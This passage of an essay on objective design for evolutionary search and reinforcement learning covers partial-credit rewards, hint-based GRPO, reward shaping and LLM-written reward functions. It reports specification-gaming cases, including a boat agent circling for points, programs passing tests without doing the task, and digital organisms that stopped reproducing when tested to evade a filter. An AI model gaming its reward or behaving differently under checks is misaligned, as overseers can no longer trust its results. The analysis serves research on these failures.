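Partial credit can also start training, but it may not be enough to finish it. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with DELTA, a collection of artificial programming problems. Some come from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players sort robots that carry strips of coloured tape. These problems use a small programming language invented for DELTA, so the model could not have seen solutions during its original training. A program can remove a colour from the front of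 the tape, add one to the end, and send the robot along different routes depending on what it finds.

In one group of problems, the program must accept every tape that contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue, and reject all others. The original model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, scored 0% at pass@128, meaning that it solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each. Sun and colleagues compared three rewards:

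| Reward | Programs that passed every test |
|---|---|
| 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0 | Stayed at zero |
| Share of tests passed | Below 0.01% |
| Share of tests passed, then pass/fail | About 100% |

The share of tests passed rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off. A program can pass many tests without doing the task. For example, a program that rejects every tape passes all the tests where the tape should be rejected, much like the evolved multiplier that scored well by always outputting 0.

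But after training with partial credit, the model could produce complete solutions, though still very rarely. For about 450 steps after the switch to the pass/fail reward, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, and then the success rate rose suddenly. Each training step used 48 problems with 16 attempts each, or 768 programs. Even a success rate of 0.01% would produce one complete solution every 13 steps on average, and when only one attempt at a problem succeeds, GRPO gives it a large advantage.

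A run stopped after 400 steps would have looked stalled. Saving successful programs and reusing them in later training made the jump happen earlier, although the model then took longer to reach its final level. Showing the model which tests it had failed also made the jump happen earlier but made training less stable.

The two-stage reward failed on a harder group of Manufactoria problems, where the share of tests passed rose slightly and levelled off, and no program ever passed every test. Sun and colleagues also tried training the model on easier problems first, as an alternative to partial credit. Practice on recognising patterns in the tape prepared the model for the original task, but practice on treating the colours as binary numbers did not, although the two kinds of problem were about equally difficult. As in the graph experiment, success depended on whether the easier problems called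 for the same kind of solution as the original task.

### Starting from part of a solution

When a problem has no useful partial credit or easier version, a designer can show the model the beginning of a solution. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, did this with maths problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening section of a human-written solution that let the model finish at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening of less than a quarter of the solution. They trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without these hints, requiring it only to continue from a hint, not to imitate it.

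The table shows how often the trained models solved the same 256 hard problems. Some runs also included easy problems, which the original model solved about 30% of the time.

| Training problems | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Hard, with hints added | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% |
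| Hard and 256 easy, with hints added | 14.3% | 38.9% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with hints added | 14.0% | 36.4% |

Training directly on the full human solutions did much worse, with 2.0% of problems solved in one attempt and 12.4% in 16. Qu and colleagues say that imitation disrupts the model's own way of reasoning. They also tried rewarding less predictable text and rewarding at least one success in a group of attempts. Neither made more hard problems solvable, and the first made the model's output increasingly random.

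Qu and colleagues suggest that practice with hints helps the model solve problems without them because it often goes back over the earlier steps while it works, and so learns to succeed from points it could have reached by itself. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer back to anything in the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but did worse without them, as their explanation predicts.

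### When easy problems get in the way

Adding easy problems made training succeed in the graph experiment but slowed it in Qu and colleagues' experiment. The formula for groups explains part of the difference. Qu and colleagues used eight attempts per problem. At least one attempt succeeds 94% of the time on an easy problem with a 30% success rate, but only about 5% of the time on a hard one with a 0.6% success rate. With 256 of each, about 241 easy problems and 12 hard ones would influence the first round of updates. The model keeps improving on problems where it already earns rewards, which can hold back progress on the others. Qu and colleagues call this ray interference.

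A smaller experiment paired one hard problem with one easy one. An easy problem closely related to the hard one made learning slightly faster, while an unrelated one made it much slower. The easy graphs that worked for Prakash and Buvanesh needed exactly the same procedure as the hard ones, but the problems in a maths collection may have little in common beyond the subject.

Adding easy problems still improved the model's performance on other tests. The model scored 61.9% on the 2025 AIME, a maths competition, after training on a mixture of hard problems and 1,000 easy ones, compared with 49.6% after training on hard problems alone. A designer who looked only at this score would conclude that the mixture had worked, even though the model had made little progress on the hard problems.

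### Training for a prompt without hints

A model that trains with hints practises on prompts that it won't see in use. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, try to correct for this by weighting each answer according to how much it depended on the hint. In simplified form, the weight of an answer *y* is

*w*(*y*) = P(*y* | problem) / P(*y* | problem and hint).

The weight is 1 if the model would have been just as likely to write the answer without the hint, and close to 0 if it mostly copied the hint.

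Suppose the model succeeds with probability *p* without the hint and *q* with it. Multiplying an answer's weight by its probability with the hint gives its probability without the hint. Adding these products over all correct answers gives *p*, and dividing by *q* gives their average weight, *p*/*q*. Similarly, the average weight of incorrect answers is (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). With *p* = 1% and *q* = 50%, correct answers have an average weight of 0.02 and incorrect answers 1.98.

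If *p* is exactly 0, the correction gives every success a weight of 0. In the idealised version that Agrawal and colleagues analyse, the average update is the same as it would be without hints, so it shrinks to 0 as *p* does. Hints can still help when *p* is small, because training then uses many successes with small weights instead of a rare success with full weight, which can make the estimate steadier. The working algorithm limits the weights' effect on an update, so it doesn't match the idealised version exactly.

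Agrawal and colleagues tested it on 595 maths problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all 64 attempts. They gave the model the shortest hint that worked, with hint lengths in steps of 20% of the solution, and wrote their own version of POPE for comparison.

| Method | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | Three other maths tests, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.7% | 4.7% | 26.8% |
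| GRPO without hints | 1.0% | 7.0% | 27.8% |
| POPE | 6.8% | 13.2% | 30.3% |
| Off-Context GRPO | 6.2% | 14.8% | 31.7% |

Hints made a much bigger difference here than in Qu and colleagues' study, where ordinary training raised the success rate from 0.6% to 13.6%. Agrawal and colleagues made four passes through the data, and at the original success rate only about 28 of the 595 groups would contain a success in each pass. The length of training may not be the only reason for the difference, because the two studies also used different models and problems.

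Hints were less reliable with smaller models. On the three other tests, two earlier hint-based methods scored below ordinary GRPO for models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion weights, while Off-Context GRPO scored above it. Agrawal and colleagues ran each method only once and implemented the competing methods themselves, so small differences in score are weak evidence.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

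These experiments bear on a dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. Sun and colleagues summarise both sides. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that trained models do better with one attempt per problem, but the original models do at least as well when both get many attempts. Fang Wu and colleagues (2025) argued on theoretical grounds that this kind of training can't go beyond what the original model can represent. However, Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that longer training extended a model's abilities on puzzles where it had performed poorly.

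Tasks that a model never solves at first seem ideal for testing whether training can teach it something new, since it can't become more reliable at something it never does. When only success earns a reward and no attempt succeeds, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing about the task, as sceptics argue. In each of the successful experiments, the researchers added either credit for individual tests, easier graphs, or part of a human solution. The results show that a model can learn to solve such tasks with this extra information, but they don't show that it can do so from the pass/fail reward alone.

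It is also hard to show that a model's initial success rate is zero. If a model fails all of 128 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence), and at that rate almost a third of groups of 16 attempts would contain a success. Qu and colleagues chose problems that a model had failed 128 times each, but when they tested it again, it solved 7.4% of them within 16 attempts. Ordinary training also improved its performance on those problems, which would have been impossible if every success rate had been zero.

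Sun and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Their model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems, which puts its average success rate below about 0.023%. After training, it solved nearly all of the problems.

A sceptic could reply that even this success rate isn't zero, because a language model gives almost every possible text some probability. If a correct program has 200 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time) and the model gives each correct token a 90% probability, it will write the whole program about once in 1.4 billion attempts. We could say the model already had the ability, but nobody could have used it. Much of the disagreement is about whether raising a success rate from one in a billion to nearly 100% counts as adding an ability.

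Scores based on many attempts can also make the original model look more capable than it is. Checkers for maths problems usually test only the final answer, and every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. With 1,024 random guesses, there is a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once. Guessing is much less of a concern with Manufactoria, where a program has to pass every test.

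Agrawal and colleagues' results fit fairly well with the idea that training makes a model's existing abilities more reliable. With the smallest model, their method had a higher average score on the three other tests than ordinary GRPO with one attempt (19.4% versus 17.6%), but a slightly lower one with 16 attempts (38.5% versus 39.0%). On the hard training problems, by contrast, Qu and colleagues' hints helped more with 16 attempts than with one. Sun and colleagues conclude that both effects occur, depending on the task and the training.

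They also tested how far new skills extend, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on separate skills, such as handling a moving box or gravity, the model solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of them, up from almost none. It still solved almost no problems with a qualitatively different kind of motion, such as a ball that repeats the same path for ever.

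## Revising the objective, and when that is impossible

A stall can have several causes besides a bad objective, so it is worth running a few cheap tests before rewriting the objective.

### Finding the fault

The simplest test is to score a random sample of designs and count the distinct scores. If 1,000 random designs all score the same, we can be 95% confident that less than 0.3% of the design space scores anything else. Scoring one design several times also helps, because noise can make a flat objective look varied. A flat sample doesn't prove that the objective is useless. In the clique problem from an earlier section, random groups of 25 people almost always score zero, but the scores of pairs are informative, so the designer should sample very simple designs separately.

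Sampling also can't reveal a narrow peak. A user of the design program Grasshopper gave its evolutionary solver a fitness function with a very high peak at just one of a slider's 3,141,593 settings. In the forum thread *David,how to aviod this defect by evolutionary solver*, David Rutten calculated that trying every setting at 5 milliseconds each would take nearly four and a half hours, and that trying every combination of two such sliders would take about 1,500 years. He advised the user to make the fitness function reasonably continuous, because the settings near the peak gave no sign of it.

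A more informative test is to put a known good design into the search by hand. If no such design is known, a solution to a smaller version of the problem may work instead.

| Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The encoding can't represent the design | Encoding |
| The design scores badly | Objective, or a mistake in the code that calculates it |
| It scores well, but any small change makes it score like a random design | Objective gives no guidance near the solution |
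| Small changes cost only a little, but the search can't repair a slightly damaged copy | The way the search alters designs |
| The search repairs damaged copies but gets nowhere from random designs | Guidance far from the solution, or the budget |

The yes/no sorting requirement from the first section is an example of an objective that gives no guidance near the solution.

### Fitness-distance correlation

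Forrest and Jones (1995) proposed a single number to summarise how well an objective guides a search. The designer takes *m* designs, records each one's score *f* and its distance *d* from the nearest best design, and calculates

*r* = *C* / (σ_F · σ_D), where *C* = (1/*m*) Σ (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)(*d*ᵢ − *d̄*).

Here *f̄* and *d̄* are the averages of the scores and distances, and σ_F and σ_D are their standard deviations. For bit strings, the distance is usually the number of bits that differ. If the search maximises the score, an *r* below −0.15 suggests that the problem is easy, and an *r* above 0.15 suggests that it is misleading. For values in between, the designer has to plot scores against distances and look for a pattern.

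We can calculate *r* over the whole design space for three objectives from earlier sections. Counting correct bits gives exactly −1, because each wrong bit lowers the score by one point. The four-bit trap gives about +0.34, which correctly marks it as misleading. A needle among 20-bit strings gives −0.004, and a plot would show no pattern.

The calculation works only if the best design is already known. Forrest and Jones claimed only that it predicts how genetic algorithms perform on many problems with known solutions. A designer with a stalled search can at best try it on a smaller version of the problem and hope the full version behaves similarly.

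Altenberg (1997), in *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis*, found a problem where the measure fails even when the solution is known. The best string is all 1s, and the score falls with the number of switches between 0 and 1 along the string. A string with *s* switches, at distance *d* from the best string, scores

max(1 − *ns* / (2*d*(*n* − *d*)), 0).

The division matters because strings with about half their bits wrong tend to have more switches. A random string at distance *d* has 2*d*(*n* − *d*)/*n* switches on average, and dividing by this number removes the connection between score and distance.

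Flipping every bit of a string leaves its score unchanged but changes its distance from *d* to *n* − *d*, so the average distance is *n*/2 at every score and the correlation is zero. (Altenberg lowered the score of the all-zeros string slightly to leave only one best string, which has a negligible effect on *r*.) The plot shows no useful pattern either, so the method predicts that the problem is hard.

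A genetic algorithm that used recombination without mutation found it fairly easy. Altenberg ran it 200 times for each string length:

| Bits | Successful runs | Average evaluations in successful runs | Average for listing strings in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100% | 56,300 | 8.4 million |
| 32 | 93% | 164,000 | 2.1 billion |
| 50 | 41% | 1 million | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |

Some runs failed because the population became uniform too early. But even if every failed 50-bit run used its full allowance of two million evaluations, restarting until one succeeded would take only about four million on average.

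Recombination works well here because it can join long runs of 1s. Cutting 11110000 and 00001111 in the middle and swapping the tails produces 11111111 in one step, although four bits were wrong in each parent. When Altenberg used mutation alone on the same objective, the search usually reached one of these half-and-half strings but never the best one. With 64 bits, a half-and-half string scores 0.97, while a string with one wrong bit scores at most 0.49.

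Altenberg got the right prediction when he measured distance by how many recombinations separate two strings. He also tested a measure that doesn't require a known solution: how often offspring score higher than their parents. It predicted both the success of recombination and the failure of mutation. Calculating it takes as much computation as running the search, but a designer can do so from the records of a failed run. Altenberg points out that the measure is misleading on the long path problem described earlier, where improvements stay common throughout the climb but the climb takes far too long.

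### Giving credit for a necessary step

If the tests suggest that the objective is the problem, the designer can add an auxiliary objective, which rewards something that helps the search reach the real goal. In scheduling, for example, suppose a rush order has five two-hour steps, *a* to *e*, that must be done in sequence, and is due at hour 10. The current schedule starts *a*, *b* and *c* at hours 0, 2 and 4, but delays *d* until hour 8 and *e* until hour 10, so the order finishes two hours late.

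A mutation that moves *d* from hour 8 to hour 6 makes it possible to start *e* earlier. But *e* still starts at hour 10, and the order still finishes at hour 12. An objective that measures only lateness gives this schedule the same score as the old one, so selection does not favor it.

The designer can fix this by also scoring how late each step starts compared with its earliest possible time:

| Schedule | Order finishes | Total delay of the steps |
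|---|---|---|
| Original | Hour 12 | 4 hours |
| *d* moved to hour 6 | Hour 12 | 2 hours |
| *e* then moved to hour 8 | Hour 10 | 0 hours |

The choice of measure matters because moving *d* would not change the total idle time between steps, which sounds like an equally sensible measure. The move closes a two-hour gap before *d* and opens another after it.

An auxiliary objective can also outweigh the main goal. If the score adds up delays across the whole factory, a schedule might score better by reducing delays on ten unimportant orders than by finishing the rush order on time. The designer can prevent this by using the auxiliary score only to break ties between schedules that do equally well on the main goal.

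### Rewards for progress

Rewarding a reinforcement-learning agent for progress can lead it to maximise that reward instead of reaching the goal. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They first rewarded it for riding towards the goal, without penalising it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, collecting the reward on every lap.

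Adding intermediate rewards like this is called reward shaping. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides, reduces the bicycle's problem to four positions in a row that lead to a goal. The agent loses 1 point for each move between positions and earns 100 for the final move to the goal, so riding straight there from the far end earns 97. A bonus of 3 for each forward move between positions raises this to 106. But the agent now earns 2 for moving forward and loses only 1 for moving back, so it gains a point each time it does both and can earn more than 106 by repeating this for long enough.

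Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A move from *s* to *s′* then earns an extra reward of

*F* = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor. If the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and there is no discounting, a forward move still earns a bonus of 3, but a backward move now loses 3. Going forward and back costs 2 points, as it did before shaping.

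We can see why this works in general by adding up the extra rewards. Over the first two moves, with the second discounted by γ, they come to

γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀) + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] = γ²Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₀).

The potential of the middle state cancels out. After *n* moves, the added reward totals γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀), whatever route the agent took. The first term disappears if the task ends in a state with zero potential, or if it never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every policy's total reward then changes by the same amount, −Φ(*s*₀), so the best policy is still the best and near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

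Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the original rewards, can make the agent prefer a worse policy in some environment, unless the designer knows more about how the environment behaves.

The ideal potential for a state is the total reward that the best policy would earn from there, and using it makes learning easy. A designer who knew this potential would already have solved the problem, but a rough estimate can still help. In one of Ng and colleagues' test worlds, an agent crosses a grid, and each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. They estimated the number of moves left by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of this number as the potential.

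The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy, but not that the agent learns faster. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of shaping depends on the agent's initial estimates and on the original rewards. If γ is 0.99 and a good move raises the potential from 100 to 100.5, the extra reward is 0.99 × 100.5 − 100, or −0.505. An agent that starts by valuing every action at 0 will then rate this good move below the ones it hasn't tried. Subtracting 100 from every potential changes the extra reward to +0.495 without changing which states the designer prefers. Müller and Kudenko derive how to use such shifts to make shaping more effective.

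### When the original reward is already wrong

Potential-based shaping also preserves the best policy when that policy is not what the designer wants. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20% more on average than human players.

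A potential based on distance around the course wouldn't have fixed this, because circling the lagoon would still have scored more than finishing. The designer would have had to remove the points for targets or limit how often each target could give them.

A reward only for finishing the race would give the agent no reason to circle, but an untrained agent might never finish and so learn nothing. Rewarding targets along the route lets the agent learn before it can finish, but it may then collect targets instead of finishing. A common compromise is to reward each target only once. This stops the agent from collecting the same target forever, but can still encourage detours if a target's reward outweighs the time needed to reach it.

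### Human judgement in place of a formula

In interactive evolution, a person judges the designs, so nobody has to write a formula for what makes a design promising. Users of Picbreeder, the picture-breeding website described earlier, could recognise an interesting picture without defining what made it interesting.

But human judgement is slow. If a user sees 15 pictures at a time and gives up after 20 generations, the search gets only 300 evaluations. Choosing one picture out of 15 supplies at most 3.9 bits of information, so 20 choices supply at most 78. Picbreeder got around this limit by letting users continue from each other's work. A person also has to see a difference between the candidates. If 15 robots all lie motionless on the floor, an expert may be no better than a fitness function at choosing between them.

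People can also judge just a few attempts while a formula scores the rest. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. It also suggested inferring a reward function from many similar games, but warned that a neural network trained to do this could give high rewards to behaviour that serves no sensible goal.

### Rewards written by language models

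Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write and revise reward functions. In *Eureka* (2023), the best-known system of this kind, the process works as follows:

1. The model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions.
2. The system trains an agent with each one.
3. A separate fitness function measures how well each agent performs the task.
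4. The model receives the best reward function and a summary of its training statistics, and writes a new batch.

According to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), Eureka's rewards did better than ones written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Rewards from another system, Text2Reward, matched or beat expert ones on most of 17 tasks.

These systems use one objective to search for another. If every reward function in a batch produces an agent that completely fails the task, the separate fitness function gives them all the same score, and the search for a better reward is also on a plateau. The training statistics may still help, but *RDA* (2026) criticises them as coarse and purely numerical. The process also takes a lot of computation, because each revision requires full training runs, as *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out. Eureka writes 16 reward functions per round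 by default, according to *RF-Agent* (2026), so ten rounds would take 160 training runs.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined how often rewards written by LLMs fail. Most of their tasks were small grid worlds in which an agent might have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward function for each task, either in one attempt or with up to three revisions after short trial runs. Each figure below is the success rate at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

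| Task | Original reward | One attempt | With revisions | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Generated rewards helped most on tasks that had clear intermediate steps and that agents rarely completed without help. They worsened performance on LavaGap and FourRooms, where agents already succeeded fairly often. No reward function enabled agents to solve BlockedUnlockPickup, which requires them to move a ball before they can use the key. Wang and colleagues conclude that shaping alone can't solve this task, but they tried only one learning algorithm, with a fixed amount of training.

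The average for DoorKey-8×8 was 58.3%, but the standard deviation was 47 percentage points because some reward functions worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all. Results varied much less when Wang and colleagues trained agents repeatedly with the same reward function.

One common fault was rewarding an activity that the agent could repeat. In one case, the model gave 0.02 points for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. The model also made mistakes about the simulator, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions. Rewards too weak to have any effect were less common.

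The system checks for two of these faults after each trial run. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, it warns the model that the agent may be collecting bonuses instead of finishing. If the average reward and the success rate are both below 0.1, it warns that the guidance may be too weak. These rules distinguish probable convergence on the wrong behavior from a probable stall, but they need an independent measure of success. They also give false alarms. In a test with only three runs, KeyCorridor's success rate rose from 71% to 100% when Wang and colleagues switched off the first warning.

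It is unclear how much the revisions themselves helped. The model's instructions for revising included a list of common faults, which it didn't have in the one-attempt condition. When Wang and colleagues removed the list and the warnings and gave the model only the results of the trial run, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Restoring only the list brought success back to 87.6% and 70.7%. They then added the list to the one-attempt condition and compared the two conditions with three language models on two tasks. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Writing several reward functions and keeping the best was also competitive with revising one.

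Newer models still make some of these mistakes. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) had models including GPT-5.2 write complete training environments. Letting a model correct its code after errors helped it produce environments that ran, but on the harder tasks, agents trained in them often failed to learn what was intended. In some cases, badly scaled extra rewards outweighed the main one.

Language models seem to be better at recognising success than at guiding an agent towards it, perhaps because writing a check only requires knowing what the finished task looks like. In *SEES* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote pass/fail checks for 18 simulated household robot tasks. Across 900 recorded attempts, its checks closely matched the official ones, with agreement figures of about 96–98%. The tasks differ from those in the other studies, so the results aren't directly comparable.

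### Objectives that can't be improved from results

An objective is unrefinable if its designer can't use the results of earlier runs to improve it. One reason is that runs take too long. If each run takes a month, a designer testing one objective at a time can try at most 12 a year. A run can also fail by chance, even with a good objective. When Lenski and colleagues rewarded all nine logic functions, 46% of their populations evolved EQU, so a single failed run would have been weak evidence against the rewards. Five failures in a row would happen by chance about 5% of the time, so a designer might need five runs to reject one objective with reasonable confidence.

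Shorter trial runs use less compute but can give the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues tested trial runs of different lengths on KeyCorridor, with three repetitions of each. The final success rate was 49% after trials of 300 episodes, 40% after 500 and 100% after 800. A short trial would also have led to the rejection of the two-stage reward that eventually worked in Sun and colleagues' programming experiment.

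The designer may also be unable to recognise partial progress. A good combination lock gives no sign when two of its three numbers are right, so a record of failed attempts doesn't help anyone write a better fitness function. Rutten similarly warned the Grasshopper user that some problems have no workable fitness function, because the inputs have no continuous relationship to the quality of the result.

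An all-or-nothing score doesn't show what is wrong with a design, even one that is nearly right. If a machine works only when all ten of its parts are correct, there are 1,023 possible combinations of faulty parts, and the machine scores 0 with any of them. The designer can test the parts separately only if each part does something measurable on its own.

More detailed feedback doesn't always lead to the right correction either. In *HuGo* (2026), a language model wrote control programs for simulated humanoid robots and revised them after seeing the results. When the task involved picking up a box, the programs often moved the hands straight to the width of the box without first clearing its sides, so the hands swept against it. The model didn't reliably correct this from the feedback. With one of the robot controllers, a short hint about the geometry raised the success rate of the best of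 ten programs from 24.9% to 72.3%.

Wrong convergence is often easier to correct because it leaves a design to inspect, although this helps only if somebody inspects it and understands what is wrong. Anyone who watches the boat circle the lagoon can see that it is collecting targets instead of racing, and the bicycle's circles show that riding away from the goal should be penalized. A search stuck on a plateau leaves designs no better than random ones, but a search stuck on a local peak is more informative. In Lehman and Stanley's maze, robots gathered in dead ends near the goal, which shows that straight-line distance was the wrong measure.

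A designer who can't improve the objective can still change the encoding or the way the search alters designs, start from a better design, accept a less ambitious result, or try novelty search. If the objective is completely flat, giving the same search more computation helps little, because doubling the computation only about doubles a small chance of success.

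## How common these failures are

No general figure seems to exist for how often automated searches stall or converge on the wrong design. Researchers have counted failures for particular benchmarks, training runs and groups of practitioners, but they use different units, so we can't compare the percentages directly.

### What to count

The failure rate depends on what we count. Suppose a designer runs ten searches for the same machine. The first six exploit a loophole in the score, so the designer closes it. The next three find nothing, and the tenth succeeds. If we count all the runs, 60% converged wrongly and 30% stalled. If we count only the runs after the revision, three out of four stalled and none converged wrongly. If we count projects, the failure rate is zero, because the only project eventually succeeded.

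The choice of unit matters just as much in real experiments. In Lenski and colleagues' EQU experiment, 54% of runs failed even though every simpler function was rewarded, but a designer who needs only one success would get it about 95% of the time with five runs.

### Catalogues of surprises

Much of the evidence on wrong convergence is anecdotal. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues used mailing lists to ask researchers who run evolution on computers for stories. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. In one, Karl Sims scored simulated creatures by their average speed over ten seconds, and they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. In another, a search for lens designs beat earlier solutions by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick.

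Lehman and colleagues write that a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected is "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners". The claim covers surprises, not all failed runs. They sort their stories into misspecified fitness functions, exploited bugs, results that exceeded expectations, and resemblances to nature. These categories all require the search to have produced something interesting, so they exclude runs that ended with designs no better than random ones.

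The collection also can't show how often either failure occurs, because nobody knows how many projects the 90 submissions came from. Selective reporting could make the rarer failure look more common. Suppose 300 of 1,000 projects stall and 30 converge on a wrong solution, and researchers write up 1% of the stalls and half of the wrong solutions. Readers then see three stalls and 15 wrong solutions, although stalls were ten times as common. The real reporting rates are unknown. Lehman and colleagues say most unexpected results also go unpublished, because researchers tend to treat them as frustrating distractions.

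Another difficulty is that some of the scores in such stories were poor from the start. A reader commenting on *Reward hacking and Goodhart's law by evolutionary algorithms*, a forum post about the collection, says that many of the cases involve ill-advised measures that don't match the goal even in typical situations. The reader wants to separate these from measures that fail in other ways. A count that mixes the two would be of little use for estimating how often a carefully written objective fails.

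The anecdotes are more useful for showing what happens after a revision. Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving faster reproduction, so he tested each mutant separately and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing when they received the test's fixed inputs. He then used the same random inputs in the test as in the normal environment, but the organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time, so some still passed. His third method, which tracked reproduction rates along each line of descent, worked.

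William Punch and a group of physicists had less success when they searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The first search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their energy model, the next search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

### Stalls in molecular design

Benchmarks run every method on every task and record the failures too. *Sample Efficiency Matters* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) compared 25 methods for designing drug-like molecules on 23 tasks. Each method had five runs per task, and each run could evaluate 10,000 molecules from a design space of perhaps 10⁶⁰. Each task scores molecules from 0 to 1. The main measure is the average score of the ten best molecules found so far, averaged over the whole run, so it rewards methods that find good molecules early.

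On a task called valsartan_smarts, nine of the ten best methods scored 0.000. The exception, a reinforcement-learning method called REINVENT that ranked first overall, averaged about 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.36. Four runs at 0 and one at about 0.9 would give those figures, so only one of the 50 runs by these ten methods appears to have scored above zero.

The score for this task depends on whether a molecule contains a particular substructure. If every molecule without it scores 0, the search starts on a plateau. But all ten methods scored at least 0.49 on two other tasks that also test for substructures, so a yes/no test within a score doesn't always stall the search.

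Results on another task, sitagliptin_mpo, depended heavily on the method. Five of the ten methods scored below 0.1, and REINVENT came last with 0.02. Three genetic algorithms that edit molecules directly scored between 0.36 and 0.43. A fourth, SynNet, which alters a numerical summary of the molecule and then converts it into a recipe for making a molecule, scored 0.03. All ten methods had the same objective and budget, so we can't give a stall rate for an objective without also naming the search method.

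The ten best methods and 23 tasks make 230 combinations. Counting the low scores gives very different rates depending on what we require:

| Required score | Combinations that fall short | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 of 230 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 94 of 230 | 41% |

These figures are rough, because a method that improves late in a run can have a low average and still end with good molecules. The highest possible score can also be below 1. For a standard measure of drug-likeness, Gao and colleagues put the maximum at about 0.948, which even random sampling can reach. On the other hand, the table leaves out the 15 weakest methods.

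The failure rate also depends on how many evaluations the search is allowed. Gao and colleagues note that laboratory experiments and accurate simulations are expensive, so a realistic budget may be only hundreds of evaluations. Within that limit, the methods could solve only a few easy tasks.

This benchmark can't measure wrong convergence, because it treats the score as the true goal. Gao and colleagues removed one common score that would have made wrong convergence easy. That score estimates how readily a molecule dissolves in fat compared with water, and a search can raise it indefinitely by adding carbon atoms, which is not a meaningful aim in drug design. They also say it is unclear which of the remaining tasks most resembles a real pharmaceutical goal, and that real goals are probably harder.

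### Tasks and evaluations missing from the count

A stall rate is harder to calculate from later results on these tasks, because studies leave out different ones. *MolLIBRA* (2026), which combines a genetic algorithm with models that predict scores, reports 22 "selected" tasks. An updated version of *Small Molecule Optimization with Large Language Models* (2024) says the missing task is valsartan_smarts. It also lists one study that reports only 13 tasks and another that reports a zero for valsartan_smarts. There may be good reasons for these choices, but if a method scores 0 on one task and the study omits that task, the stall rate falls from one in 23 to zero.

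Some studies also undercount evaluations. According to *Small Molecule Optimization with Large Language Models*, several methods with a nominal budget of 10,000 evaluations first use the task's score to screen about 250,000 molecules, which aren't counted toward the budget. A method that succeeds with these extra evaluations might still stall with only 10,000.

Recent methods seem to need fewer evaluations. SEISMO, in which a language model proposes molecules after reading a description of the task, has a total score of 18.2 out of 23 when limited to 1,000 evaluations. REINVENT, which led the 2022 comparison, scored 14.2 with a limit of 10,000. However, *SEISMO* (2026) warns that the language model's training data may have included the tasks and their solutions. If so, part of the improvement comes from prior exposure to the answers rather than from a better search.

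### Problems that a language model never solves

Failures can also be measured as a share of the problems in a training set. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 15,000 maths problems with GRPO, the method described earlier that compares several answers to the same problem. They recorded the share of problems for which each model never produced a correct answer.

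| Model | Original model | Whole GRPO run |
|---|---|---|
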